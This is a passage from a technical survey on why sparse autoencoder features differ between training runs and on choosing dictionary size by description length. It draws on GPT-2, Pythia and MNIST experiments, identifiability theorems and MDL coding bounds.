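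Fixing the starting weights can make features look stable across runs even when training has not made the runs more alike. Archetypal SAEs, introduced by Fel and colleagues in 2025, build their dictionary entries from k-means centres. The published comparison used the same centres in every run, so the decoders were identical before training. When Brzozowski and Chung gave ordinary TopK SAEs identical starting decoders on Pythia-160M, the average distance between matched features (one minus their cosine) fell to 0.112, from 0.200 with random starts. The archetypal SAEs scored 0.170, so the shared start was enough to explain their advantage over randomly started ordinary SAEs.

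They recommend measuring the distance between runs throughout training. If the data determine the features, the distance should start high and fall. With random starts, the average distance from a feature to the nearest feature in the other run fell to about 0.17 for ordinary SAEs and 0.35 for archetypal SAEs after 50 million tokens.

The same problem can affect comparisons between layers. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They suspect that the shared seed helped another group match features between neighbouring layers.

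The effects of the seed and the training data could be measured separately by training SAEs with two seeds on each of two separate sets of documents. Comparing SAEs trained on the same documents with different seeds would measure the effect of the seed, and comparing SAEs trained with the same seed on different documents would measure the effect of the data. Comparing SAEs that differ in both would show the combined effect.

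### ICASSO and stability selection

The results of independent component analysis (ICA), which separates mixed signals into components that are as statistically independent as possible, can also depend on the starting point. ICASSO, which Himberg and Hyvärinen introduced in 2003, runs ICA many times with new starting values, resampled data or both. It then clusters the components from all the runs by their absolute correlation. A tight cluster that is far from the others represents a component that ICA finds reliably. Each cluster's score is the average similarity among its members minus their average similarity to components outside it.

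ICASSO needs no anchor run, but it compares every pair of components, which is impractical for large dictionaries. The 96 GPT-2 dictionaries contain about 1.6 million features, or more than a trillion pairs. Matching one anchor dictionary against the other 95 takes about 25 billion comparisons. Song and colleagues took their measure, the average cosine after one-to-one matching, from research on ICA.

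Stability selection, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann introduced in 2010, applies a similar idea to choosing variables for a statistical model. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) describes it as repeating the selection on many random subsamples and keeping the variables whose selection frequency reaches a threshold τ. A reappearance probability is the equivalent frequency for learned features, measured across seeds instead of subsamples.

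Stability selection can also limit the number of mistakes. If each subsample selects q of p variables on average, Meinshausen and Bühlmann's bound on the expected number of false selections is

q² / ((2τ − 1)p)

With 1,000 variables, 50 selections per subsample and a threshold of 0.9, the bound is about three. It assumes that the method does at least as well as random guessing and that all irrelevant variables are equally likely to be selected.

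Stability selection's guarantee does not apply to SAEs. The method starts with a fixed list of variables, each either relevant or not, whereas an SAE creates new features in every run, and researchers have no agreed definition of a false feature. A reappearance probability of 0.95 therefore does not limit how many of the stable features are false.

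## Why training runs disagree and what makes them agree

When SAEs are trained on the same activations and differ only in their random seed, many of their features don't match. Several dictionaries may explain the activations equally well, or there may be one best dictionary that training often fails to find. Better training can make runs agree on the best dictionary only if there is just one, so it helps to first ask when data could have come from only one dictionary, which is the question of identifiability.

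### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, studied data in which every point is a weighted sum of at most k out of m true features. They proved that such data determine the features, up to order and scale, under two conditions:

- Any 2k features are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. This is the *spark condition*, and it ensures that no point can be built from k features in two different ways.
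- The data include enough points from enough different combinations of features.

The case k = 2 shows why features must appear in different combinations. Points that combine features A and B fill a plane, and points that combine A and C fill another. The two planes meet in a line, which is the direction of A. If A appears only with B, there is no second plane, so A's direction can't be identified within the first.

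One of Hillar and Sommer's guarantees requires k + 1 random points from every possible combination of k features:

N = (k + 1) × C(m, k)

Here C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of m. With 16 features and three active at a time, N is 4 × 560 = 2,240 points. Song and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data of this kind, with 50,000 points in eight dimensions. The features learned by TopK SAEs had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the true ones, compared with 0.63 for SAEs with a coefficient penalty. Song and colleagues also proved that TopK SAEs must learn the same dictionary if they reconstruct varied enough data perfectly and their encoders recover every set of k coefficients exactly.

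Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, extended the theory to noisy data. If the noise is small enough, the error in each recovered direction is at most proportional to it. They also covered dictionaries with more entries than there are features. For example, suppose 100 features are arranged in a 10 × 10 grid, and the features in each row or column appear together in many data points. A dictionary with 110 entries must contain at least 90 of the 100 features, and this guaranteed number falls by one with each additional entry.

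### Checking the conditions on GPT-2

The main SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues had 16,384 features, with 64 active for each 768-dimensional activation. If there were as many true features and they were as sparse, the spark condition would require any 128 of them to be linearly independent. Almost any set of directions in 768 dimensions satisfies this. It fails when too many features share a small subspace, since any three features in one plane are dependent.

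Checking the spark condition directly is infeasible for a large dictionary, so researchers often check the cosines between features instead. The condition is guaranteed to hold if every absolute cosine is below 1/(2k − 1), which is about 0.008 for k = 64. But any 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions include at least one pair with an absolute cosine of 0.035 or more, so no dictionary of this size can pass the test. Such a dictionary may still satisfy the spark condition, because the test is stricter than necessary.

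These SAEs are even further from meeting the requirement for varied combinations. Hillar and Sommer's formula gives more than 10¹⁸² tokens, while the SAEs were trained on a billion. Far fewer tokens may be enough, but the theorem provides no guarantee at realistic sample sizes. The noise is not small either. The SAEs explained 89% of the variance, so the typical reconstruction error was about a third as long as the activation's deviation from the mean.

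Other proofs replace these requirements with different ones. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an SAE has a unique best solution when the true features are so sparse that almost no activation contains more than one. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) allows the number of features to be unknown, but requires them to be sparse and nearly perpendicular, and its proof identifies only the smallest set that explains the data.

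Even a unique dictionary may be hard for an SAE to find. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that computing the right coefficients is difficult even when the dictionary is known, and argues that the SAE's nearly linear encoder is too simple to do it. The existing theorems give no reason to expect only one good dictionary for a set of activations, but none of this proves that there are several equally good ones.

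### Training that stops at a poor solution

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of how training can go wrong. The two true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the SAE has two learned features. Its first feature responds to both true features and reconstructs each as (½, ½), while its second never activates. The squared error is ½ for each true feature, or 1 in total, although a perfect solution exists. Changing only the encoder or only the decoder by a small amount does not reduce the error.

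They call such a solution a *partial minimum* and prove that these are common. Whenever an encoder can sort the true features into groups, with one learned feature per group, a partial minimum with that grouping exists. Its error is above zero if any group has more than one member. Different starting weights could therefore lead to different groupings.

The theorem does not prove that real training gets stuck, because training changes the encoder and decoder together. It also relies on an approximation for very sparse data, in which fewer than one true feature is active on average. Tang and colleagues' experiment on Llama 3.1 8B gives more direct evidence that training gets stuck. Restarting inactive features during training led to a lower final loss, so ordinary training had stopped short of the best solution. However, they did not measure whether restarts made separate runs agree more.

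Their analysis also shows that a dictionary with more entries than there are true features can have zero reconstruction error without containing any of the true directions. In their illustration with four true features, the loss is almost zero even though none of the learned directions match the true ones.

Poor solutions are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since longer training did not remove the unstable features in Gerasimov and colleagues' study.

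### Splitting, combining and absorbing

Runs can also disagree because a dictionary of a given size can divide the same concepts in several ways. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight SAEs on GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. They inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Features that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller SAE had missed, while those that worsened it mostly duplicated what was already there.

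Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". Many of the others were finer versions of existing features, a phenomenon called *feature splitting*.

Some features in larger dictionaries instead combined several features from smaller ones. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE could describe every coloured shape with six features, two active at a time, or with nine features such as "blue square", one active at a time. Pressure for sparsity favours the nine. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of a large SAE. The second SAE split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people and words starting with a capital E. It explained only 55% of the variance in the directions,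 so many features may not be simple combinations.

Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes, but combining features can also make dictionaries of the same size differ. With room for eight features, an SAE could learn the three colours, the three shapes and any two of the nine colour-shape combinations. If all combinations are equally common, the 36 possible dictionaries are equally good, and two runs have a one in 36 chance of learning the same one. The usual matching rule could miss this difference, because if "blue" and "square" are perpendicular, "blue square" has a cosine of 0.71 with each, just above the rule's threshold of 0.7.

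*Feature absorption* can also make runs disagree. Tang and colleagues describe a learned feature that responds to every breed of dog except border collies, which have their own feature. They prove that concepts with sub-concepts allow partial minima of this kind. If the SAE could equally well have given huskies their own feature, another run may do that instead.

The number of features an SAE learns for a topic also depends on how common the topic is. In artificial data with far more true features than the SAE could hold, Song and colleagues found that a group's share of the dictionary grew roughly as its frequency to the power 1.4, so a group ten times as common got about 25 times as many learned features. In rare groups, a few learned features had to represent many true ones, which helps explain why rare features recur less often across runs.

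A dictionary that is too large causes a different problem, because separate runs can recover the true features and still learn different surplus ones. With 80 true features and 160 learned ones, the best-matching learned features had an average cosine of 0.95 with the true ones, but features from separate runs had an average cosine of only 0.77 with each other. The second average includes the 80 surplus features, which the first leaves out.

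### Concepts that occupy a plane or a curve

A learned feature is a single direction, but some concepts seem to need more than one. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that Llama 3.1 8B represents days, colours, ages and temperatures along smooth curves and surfaces. When they gradually moved an activation from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", the model's output probabilities also changed smoothly.

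An SAE can represent a circle in two ways. It can learn a few directions that span the circle's plane and reconstruct each point as a weighted sum of them. Four directions at right angles are enough, even though the coefficients can't be negative, and rotating all four together works just as well. The SAE can also *tile* the circle with many features that each respond to a short arc, and the arcs can slide around the circle. Bhalla and colleagues often found a mixture of the two, with many overlapping features. They suggest that runs disagree partly because several sets of directions or tiles describe the same shape equally well.

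How often features from two runs match by chance depends on the number of dimensions. Suppose that two runs find the same plane and each chooses a random pair of perpendicular axes in it. If a match requires a cosine of at least 0.7, an axis from one run has a 50% chance of matching an axis from the other. If the matching rule ignores signs, every axis has a match, because it is always within 45 degrees of one of the other run's two lines. If the runs instead choose ten perpendicular axes in a shared ten-dimensional space and signs count, only about 8% of axes have a match, even though the runs have again found exactly the same subspace.

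Researchers can compare the subspaces themselves. If P and Q each contain r perpendicular unit vectors that span a subspace, the overlap is

(sum of the squared cosines between the vectors in P and those in Q) / r

This equals 1 for identical subspaces, whatever axes each run chose. For random subspaces of a d-dimensional space, it averages r/d.

### The region that unstable features share

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether this could explain the unstable features in GPT-2. They measured *effective rank*, roughly the number of dimensions that a set of directions uses. It was 59–65% of the full 768 dimensions for unstable features and 80–81% for stable ones. Part of this gap is expected, because there were only about a fifth as many unstable features, and even random directions have a lower effective rank when there are fewer of them.

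Comparing runs gives stronger evidence that the unstable features tend to lie in the same region each time, even though their individual directions differ. The main directions of the unstable features in one run described the unstable features in other runs almost as well as those in the original run. A simple classifier that Gerasimov and colleagues trained to recognise unstable directions in one run worked about as well on other runs.

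To check that a shared subspace can cause instability, Gerasimov and colleagues created artificial data from 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane, which violates the spark condition. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time.

Random axis choice can't fully explain that low figure. If each run had placed 20 independent directions in the plane, almost every one would have had a close match by chance. The SAEs probably used fewer features for the plane or mixed its directions with others. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that a shared subspace is only one possible cause of instability.

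A single dominant direction can have a similar effect. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that 47 of the 50 most important SAE features in GPT-2 failed to recur across runs. The massive activations described earlier create one direction with very high variance, and each run covers it with a different set of features. Features moderately aligned with this direction almost never recurred, while the few closely aligned with it always did. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features contributed little to reconstruction on average, but this result shows that some can be important.

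### Why crowded features recur more

Lim and colleagues found that features recur more across runs in crowded regions, where many features point in similar directions, and their activation test makes accidental matches an unlikely explanation. One might expect the opposite if instability comes from a free choice of axes. They suggest that crowded regions may contain important concepts that every run has to represent in detail.

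The two findings can both be true, because runs can share a region and still learn different directions within it. Gerasimov and colleagues' unstable features spread over more than 450 dimensions, so directions from different runs are unlikely to match by chance.

### Ways to make runs agree

A researcher can change the type of SAE, but this usually affects how well it reconstructs the activations. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the share of stable features with the share of variance explained on GPT-2:

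| SAE type | Active features | Stable | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 64 | 52% | 89.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 50% | 90.2% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 60% | 90.2% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 72% | 87.6% |
| ReLU with a coefficient penalty | 62 | 81% | 83.3% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several different numbers of active features. JumpReLU has the best trade-off in this table. It explains as much variance as TopK with 80 active features and has more stable features, but it needs 13 more active features per token. Gerasimov and colleagues also tried giving more weight to errors in low-variance directions, which reduced instability but made reconstruction much worse.

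**Weight penalties.** Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on the squared weights of TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. The share of surviving features that passed the encoder-and-decoder test rose from under 2% to about 35%, but about 90% of the features died during training. With 40 active features, only 1,699 of 16,384 survived, so the number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to about 600. They suspect that the penalty helps mainly by shrinking the dictionary, but they did not compare the penalised SAE with an unpenalised one of the reduced size.

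**Ordered dictionaries.** *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) trains the dictionary so that its first few features reconstruct the activations as well as possible on their own, then a larger set that includes them, and so on. This resembles how PCA orders directions. Ordering can settle the choice of axes if the data vary more in one direction than in another, but not if the points are spread evenly around a circle, because every direction in the plane is then equally useful.

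*Archetypal SAE* (2025), by Fel and colleagues, ties each dictionary entry to examples from the data. The method was designed for image models, and Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction from it on text. Much of its reported stability comes from the shared starting point described in the previous section.

**Ensembles and pooling.** Researchers can combine features from several runs, but joining ten dictionaries produces one that is ten times as large. Gerasimov and colleagues instead removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 features that recurred most often, and briefly trained the new dictionary on about 2 million tokens. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. On standard benchmarks, it was slightly better at identifying known concepts with one feature and slightly worse on two tests of removing specific information.

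Pooling requires several training runs, although a modest number was enough to remove most unstable features. Some features became less stable during the final training, which suggests that the less reproducible directions still help reconstruction. The researchers chose features because they recurred, which partly explains their high recurrence in the original runs. A stronger test would be to build two pooled dictionaries from separate sets of runs and compare them.

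**Comparing larger units.** If the individual axes are arbitrary, a researcher can report the subspace they span instead. Ghosh and colleagues cite evidence that the spaces spanned by SAE features are similar even across different language models. Bhalla and colleagues group features by how often they are active together or exclude each other, which can recover a curve that the SAE has split into pieces. But a subspace is harder to interpret than one feature, and large subspaces overlap substantially by chance. Two random 450-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2's activation space have an expected overlap of 0.59.

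### The case for a consistency standard

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should report agreement between runs whenever they publish an SAE. If another run produces different features, other researchers can't easily replicate findings about the original features, and they have to label the new dictionary from scratch. Agreement also matters when the training data are private, because outsiders can't check the features against the data. Applications such as steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a feature's direction to its activations, also assume that the feature is well defined.

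To support the proposal, they had a language model rate how similar the descriptions of matched features were, on a scale from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above about 0.58 averaged 8.3, compared with 1.7 for pairs below 0.11. A high cosine therefore usually means that two features have similar interpretations, at least by the model's ratings.

Song and colleagues argue that a set of SAE features is more useful if others can reproduce it, even if the features are just a convenient way to break up activations and no single set is correct. They also address the concern that a strict standard could discourage exploration. They accept that features from a single run are useful for early work, but want stronger evidence for claims about causes or safety. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, likewise recommends reporting stability alongside reconstruction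 error.

Reporting agreement between runs is easier to defend than optimising for it. Song and colleagues suggest using agreement to choose settings such as the number of active features, because agreement falls when that number is much too high or too low. But a researcher who selects only for agreement may favour methods in which the data has little influence on the dictionary.

### Agreement that comes from the method

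Features can match across training runs without reflecting anything about the network. If a researcher drew 16,384 random directions once and used them as the dictionary in every run, all the features would match with a cosine of 1. Sharing starting weights between runs or freezing directions from an earlier run can inflate agreement in the same way, though less. In a study that Jedryszek and Crook cite, 197 of about 65,000 features persisted through repeated training, but the procedure carried the selected encoder directions forward unchanged.

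Agreement is more informative when measured on the parts of the dictionary that the method leaves free. Tang and colleagues ran a similar test on artificial data, where they tied some learned features to known true directions. They scored only the true features they had not used as anchors, and the share that TopK SAEs recovered rose from 84.9% to 87.6%. Researchers can also apply a stabilising method to a null reference, such as Gaussian data with the same covariance. If agreement rises just as much there, the method is probably imposing it.

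### Using neurons instead

Single neurons are also a fixed set of units, but they come from the network itself. Each neuron in a feedforward layer applies a nonlinear function to its own input, so rotating the neurons' coordinates would change what the network computes. The activations passed between layers, which most SAEs use, have no such natural axes. Researchers who study neurons don't have to estimate the neurons' directions or choose how many there are, and there is no SAE seed to vary.

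In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputes the usual objection that neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated concepts. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in one open language model have a single main role, if positive and negative activations count separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) reports that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time. These findings fit with Arora and colleagues' result that neurons can describe a model's computations as sparsely as SAE features do.

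If this holds for other models, much of the disagreement between SAEs may be avoidable. But even if each neuron has only one role, a concept may still be spread over many neurons, in which case researchers have to decide how to group them and whether the groups are stable. Neurons are also fixed only within one trained network, and retraining it from a new seed produces a new set.

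## Choosing the number of features by description length

Researchers usually judge an SAE by its reconstruction error and its sparsity, and larger dictionaries tend to do better on both. If the three on-off features in the earlier example (French, quotation and sport) are each on half the time, independently of the others, a dictionary with one entry per feature has 1.5 active entries on average. A dictionary with seven entries, one for every combination except the empty one, reconstructs the same activations with an average of 0.875. It is sparser and just as accurate, but it no longer shows that there are only three features. On real activations, favouring low error and sparsity likewise leads towards the extreme case that Gao and colleagues describe, a huge dictionary with a single active entry.

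Description length, unlike sparsity, accounts for dictionary size, because identifying the active entries takes more bits in a larger dictionary.

### An SAE as a code

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a way to send activations to another person. The sender transmits the decoder once and then the coefficients for each activation, from which the receiver rebuilds an approximate copy. Among all SAEs whose error is below a chosen tolerance, the one with the shortest message is the *MDL-SAE*. To find it, a researcher follows five steps:

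1. Choose the largest acceptable error, measured either on the activations or on the network's predictions when the reconstructions replace them.
2. Train SAEs with many combinations of dictionary size and L0, and keep those within the tolerance.
3. Round the coefficients as coarsely as the tolerance allows.
4. Calculate the number of bits needed to send the rounded coefficients.
5. Choose the SAE that needs the fewest.

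A simple upper bound on the bits per activation is

L0 × (B + log₂ D)

Here B is the number of bits for one coefficient, and log₂ D is the number of bits needed to say which of the D entries it belongs to. Ayonrinde and colleagues apply the bound to a public SAE for GPT-2 small and compare it with two extremes, using 7 bits per coefficient throughout:

| Description of one activation | Active entries | Dictionary size | Bits |
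|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| Raw activation | 768 | none needed | 5,376 |
| One entry for every possible 128-token text | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 2,006 |

The paper gives 13,993 bits for the last row, which comes from multiplying the 7 bits by the length of the index instead of adding the two. The SAE has the shortest description with either figure. The comparison favours the SAE somewhat, because it explains only 93% of the variance while the other two descriptions are exact.

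The bound also gives a rule for when to enlarge a dictionary. Doubling D from 25,000 to 50,000 adds one bit to each index, which raises the bits per active entry from 21.6 to 22.6. The larger dictionary shortens the message only if L0 falls from 65 to below about 62 at the same error. If L0 falls only to 63, the larger dictionary is sparser but has a longer description.

The bound is loose because it includes bits for the order of the active entries, which the receiver doesn't need. Sending them as an unordered set saves about 302 bits, reducing the SAE's total to about 1,103. Doubling the number of features then shortens the description only if L0 falls below about 61, which is close to the earlier threshold.

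### When splitting a feature saves bits

If the sender and receiver know how often each feature takes each value, the average number of bits needed to send a feature's value falls to the feature's entropy. An on-off feature takes one bit if it is active half the time and 0.469 bits if it is active 10% of the time. The three features for French, quotation and sport are each active half the time, so they take 3 bits together. The seven combination entries are each active one eighth of the time and take 3.80 bits together. The three features therefore have the shorter description length, even though the seven entries are sparser.

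A dictionary entry for a combination of features can also be worth having. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider two on-off features, A and B. A dictionary can have one entry for each feature, or three entries that are never active together: A alone, B alone, and both. Suppose A and B are each active 10% of the time.

| Both active | L0, two entries | L0, three entries | Bits, two entries | Bits, three entries |
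|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 8% of the time | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

In both rows, L0 is lower with three entries, so a researcher who looks only at sparsity would always split. Description length favours splitting only when A and B are active together more than about 2.5% of the time. At 1%, the rate expected by chance, the combination is too rare to justify its own entry.

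This result depends on coding each feature separately. A sender who used the dependence between A and B could describe either dictionary in 0.680 bits when both are active 8% of the time, because each dictionary's coefficients determine the other's. Description length would then be the same for both dictionaries and could not be used to choose between them. Ayonrinde and colleagues defend separate coding by arguing that people need to understand each feature without considering all the others. They call this requirement *independent additivity*, meaning that the explanation of several features together should be the sum of their separate explanations. The criterion therefore combines a measure of compression with an assumption about what people find easy to understand.

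A hierarchical code allows one kind of dependence between features, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is. Suppose that 20% of tokens concern animals and half of those concern birds. An ordinary SAE might learn one feature for birds and another for all other animals, which together take 0.938 bits per token to encode. A hierarchical code instead encodes whether the token concerns an animal and, if it does, whether that animal is a bird. This takes 0.922 bits, although L0 rises from 0.2 to 0.3. The saving is small here, but the hierarchical code has the shorter description length whatever the frequencies, even though sparsity would favour the flat one.

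### Strokes, fragments and whole digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the full procedure on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs of many sizes directly on the images, rather than on a network's activations, and compared settings with the same mean squared error of 0.0150. Rounding each nonzero coefficient to about 5 bits changed that error by about 0.0001.

The learned features depended strongly on dictionary size. Narrow SAEs with many active features learned small fragments of digits, and the densest of them learned patterns like those of PCA. Wide SAEs with few active features learned features close to whole digits from the training set. The SAEs with the shortest description length fell between these extremes, and their features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

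This result is encouraging because strokes are a natural way to describe handwriting, but the researchers judged the features by eye, and images of digits are much simpler than a language model's activations. Ayonrinde and colleagues also cite some support from synthetic experiments by Bricken and colleagues (2023), in which the entropy changed direction when the dictionary had the correct number of features.

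As the dictionary grew in the MNIST experiment, the number of features that were never active began to rise at about the same point as the description length. The researchers did not test this pattern systematically. If it holds elsewhere, researchers could use a rise in inactive features as a sign that a dictionary is too large, without fully calculating code lengths.

### How the tolerance decides the answer

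A stricter tolerance requires more active features, more entries or both. The next table shows how much this matters for the GPT-2 SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues. It applies the bound assuming 16,384 entries and 7 bits per coefficient, and repeats the share of features that recurred reliably across runs.

| SAE type | Active features | Variance left unexplained | Bits | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
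| ReLU with a coefficient penalty | 62 | 16.7% | 1,302 | 81% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 12.4% | 1,344 | 72% |
| TopK | 64 | 10.8% | 1,344 | 52% |
| TopK | 80 | 9.8% | 1,680 | 50% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 9.8% | 1,953 | 60% |

Which SAE has the shortest description depends on the tolerance. It is the ReLU SAE at 20%, the TopK SAE with 64 active features at 12%, and the TopK SAE with 80 active features at 10%. An SAE with a shorter description can also be less stable. At a tolerance of 10%, the TopK SAE has a shorter description than the JumpReLU SAE, but fewer of its features recur.

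Sending the reconstruction error as well avoids the need to choose a tolerance, because the receiver then gets every activation to the same precision. If the error behaves like Gaussian noise of equal size in all 768 dimensions, going from 64 to 80 active features saves about 54 bits by reducing the error from 10.8% to 9.8% of the variance, but describing the extra features takes 336 bits. Under the same assumption, an active feature takes 21 bits to describe, so it shortens the total description only if it removes more than about 3.7% of the remaining squared error. The last 16 features remove only about 0.6% each, which suggests that even 64 active features may be too many for the shortest description.

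However, this calculation treats errors in all directions as equally important. A small component of an activation may have a large effect on the network's output, which is a reason to set the tolerance on the network's predictions instead.

### Different explanations with the same length

Even after description length has settled on a dictionary, an activation can have more than one explanation within it. Suppose that f₁ is the direction for French and f₂, at right angles to it, is the direction for quotation. The dictionary also contains a third direction, g = (f₂ − f₁)/√2, which a researcher has labelled "quotation in another language". The activation of a French quotation is

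f₁ + f₂ = 2f₁ + √2 g

Both sides use two entries and are exact, so they have the same L0, error and bound. But the labels would be "French, quotation" on one side and "French, quotation in another language" on the other.

Calculating the entropy instead of the bound often breaks the tie, because a coefficient of 2 for French is probably rarer than a coefficient of 1 and so takes more bits. But the difference may be a fraction of a bit, which is a weak reason to prefer one explanation over the other. In practice, the encoder returns one set of coefficients, and another encoder trained for the same dictionary might return a different set.

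Whole dictionaries can also have equal description lengths. In the earlier example of a circle, rotating the four directions changes neither the error nor the number of bits, so description length can determine how many entries the circle needs, but not which ones.

### Charging for every entry

The bound leaves out the bits needed to send the dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues justify this by noting that the sender transmits the decoder only once, so its share of the message shrinks as the data grow. By the half-log-n rule for parameters, the GPT-2 dictionary, with 25,000 entries of 768 numbers each, takes about 191 million bits for a million tokens (191 per token) and 287 million for a billion (0.29 per token). The dictionary with an entry for every 128-token text has about 10⁶⁰² entries, so its share of the message never becomes negligible.

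The same rule determines how often a feature must be active to save as many bits as its dictionary entry takes up. With a billion tokens, one dictionary entry takes about 11,500 bits. If the feature lets one active entry replace two, it saves about 22 bits each time, so it must be active about 530 times, or roughly once in every two million tokens. A criterion that doesn't count the dictionary's bits would keep even rarer features.

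Ramírez and Sapiro (2011), in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning*, had already included this cost in a method for images. They split each image into small patches and counted the bits for three parts of the message:

total length = bits for the dictionary + bits for the coefficients + bits for the remaining error

The message includes the error down to the precision of the pixels, so no error tolerance has to be chosen. The method doesn't fix L0 either. For each patch, it changes one coefficient at a time and stops when the total description length no longer falls, so a complicated patch can use more dictionary entries than a plain one. The dictionary's description length includes ½ log₂ n bits for each number in it, plus a term that is smaller for smooth entries, since neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.

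To choose the dictionary size, Ramírez and Sapiro either added entries until the total length stopped falling or started with a large dictionary and removed rarely used entries. They compared three versions on one photograph, which took 8 bits per pixel uncompressed:

| Search | Entries chosen | Bits per pixel | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with 250 entries and remove some | 170 | 5.13 | 3,900 s |
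| Add entries, refitting fully each time | 34 | 5.19 | 800 s |
| Add entries, refitting briefly each time | 20 | 5.22 | 150 s |

The dictionary sizes differ by a factor of 8.5, but their code lengths differ by less than 2%. The criterion favours 170 entries, so the searches that returned smaller counts stopped before reaching the better solution. A researcher who ran only one of those searches could not tell that it had stopped early. Reporting the code length at several dictionary sizes would show how much it varies with size and how far the exact count can be trusted.

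The method did well on practical tasks without hand-tuned settings. Its results in removing noise from photographs were close to those of a well-known method that needed several such settings. On an image made of different textures, it learned one dictionary per texture and assigned each pixel to the texture whose dictionary gave the shortest code for the surrounding area. It classified about 95% of the pixels correctly.

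A more recent approach builds the charge for each entry into training. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation*, minimise

reconstruction error + λ₁ × (sum of all coefficients) + λ₂ × (sum over entries of the entry's largest coefficient)

The second term penalizes every use of an entry, while the third penalizes each entry once, according to its largest coefficient anywhere in the data. An entry whose largest coefficient is 1 adds λ₂ to the third term whether it is used once or 100 times, so the penalty per use falls from λ₂ to λ₂/100. Training therefore tends to remove rare entries and keep those that many data points share.

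Zhao and colleagues describe the third term as the length of the model description, but it is only proportional to a length under their assumptions. It omits the bits needed to send an entry. In this respect, their method follows the coding argument less closely than Ramírez and Sapiro's does, although it is simpler to optimise.

The follow-up by Zhao, Tang and Li (2026), *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning*, compares how many of the 128 available dictionary entries different methods use on small patches of photographs.

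| Method | Entries used | Typical pixel error |
|---|---|---|
| Charge for each entry | 19 | 0.099 |
| K-SVD, a classical method | 20 | 0.152 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 61 | 0.104 |

The errors of the first and last methods differ by less than their variation across runs, so the main gain over the SAE is the smaller dictionary. The count depends on a threshold that the method calculates from the data, because an entry counts as used only if its largest coefficient exceeds that threshold.

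Zhao and colleagues also applied the method to the internal vectors of a network that processes images for a language model. Shrinking these vectors to an eighth of their size lowered accuracy from 78.5% to 76.9% on one set of questions about images. This is evidence that the method compresses well, but not that the entries match features the network uses. A penalty on the largest coefficient may work poorly on language-model activations unless researchers delete the first tokens, because one enormous value could determine the penalty for an entry whose other coefficients are small.

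### Features distorted by a low L0

Comparing code lengths after training can't repair features that the wrong L0 has already distorted. Suppose again that features A and B have directions at right angles, and that each is active 10% of the time and both together 8%. If an SAE has two entries but can use only one per activation, then with the correct directions it has to leave out one feature whenever both are active, which leaves 40% of the squared length of the activations unexplained.

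The SAE can reconstruct the data much better by keeping B and turning the entry for A about 41 degrees towards it. The SAE then uses this mixed entry both for A alone and, with a larger coefficient, for the combination, and the unexplained share falls to 4.7%. The wrong dictionary therefore has a much lower reconstruction error than the correct one. If A and B were active together only 1% of the time, the best angle would be about 6 degrees, so the distortion depends mainly on how strongly the features are correlated. In 2025, Chanin and colleagues studied how a wrong L0 affects learned features.

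Description length doesn't necessarily reveal the error. With a tolerance of 5%, the mixed dictionary qualifies and uses 0.683 bits, while the correct dictionary with both entries allowed uses 0.938. Splitting into three entries uses 0.685 bits and is exact, so it would be selected instead if the tolerance were slightly stricter.

Agreement between runs can be misleading here too. A second run could just as well keep A and turn B towards it. The mixed entries of the two runs would have a cosine similarity of 0.99, so the distorted feature would look reproducible. The remaining entries are correct, but they would not look reproducible because they would be at right angles to each other.

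### Describing the weights instead of the activations

A short description of a network's activations may still explain little about how the network computes them. Some researchers have therefore applied description length to the weights, the numbers that a network learns in training. Attribution-based parameter decomposition, a method from January 2025, divides the weights into components that add up to the original network, while minimizing the number of components used on any one input. Its main tests were on toy models.

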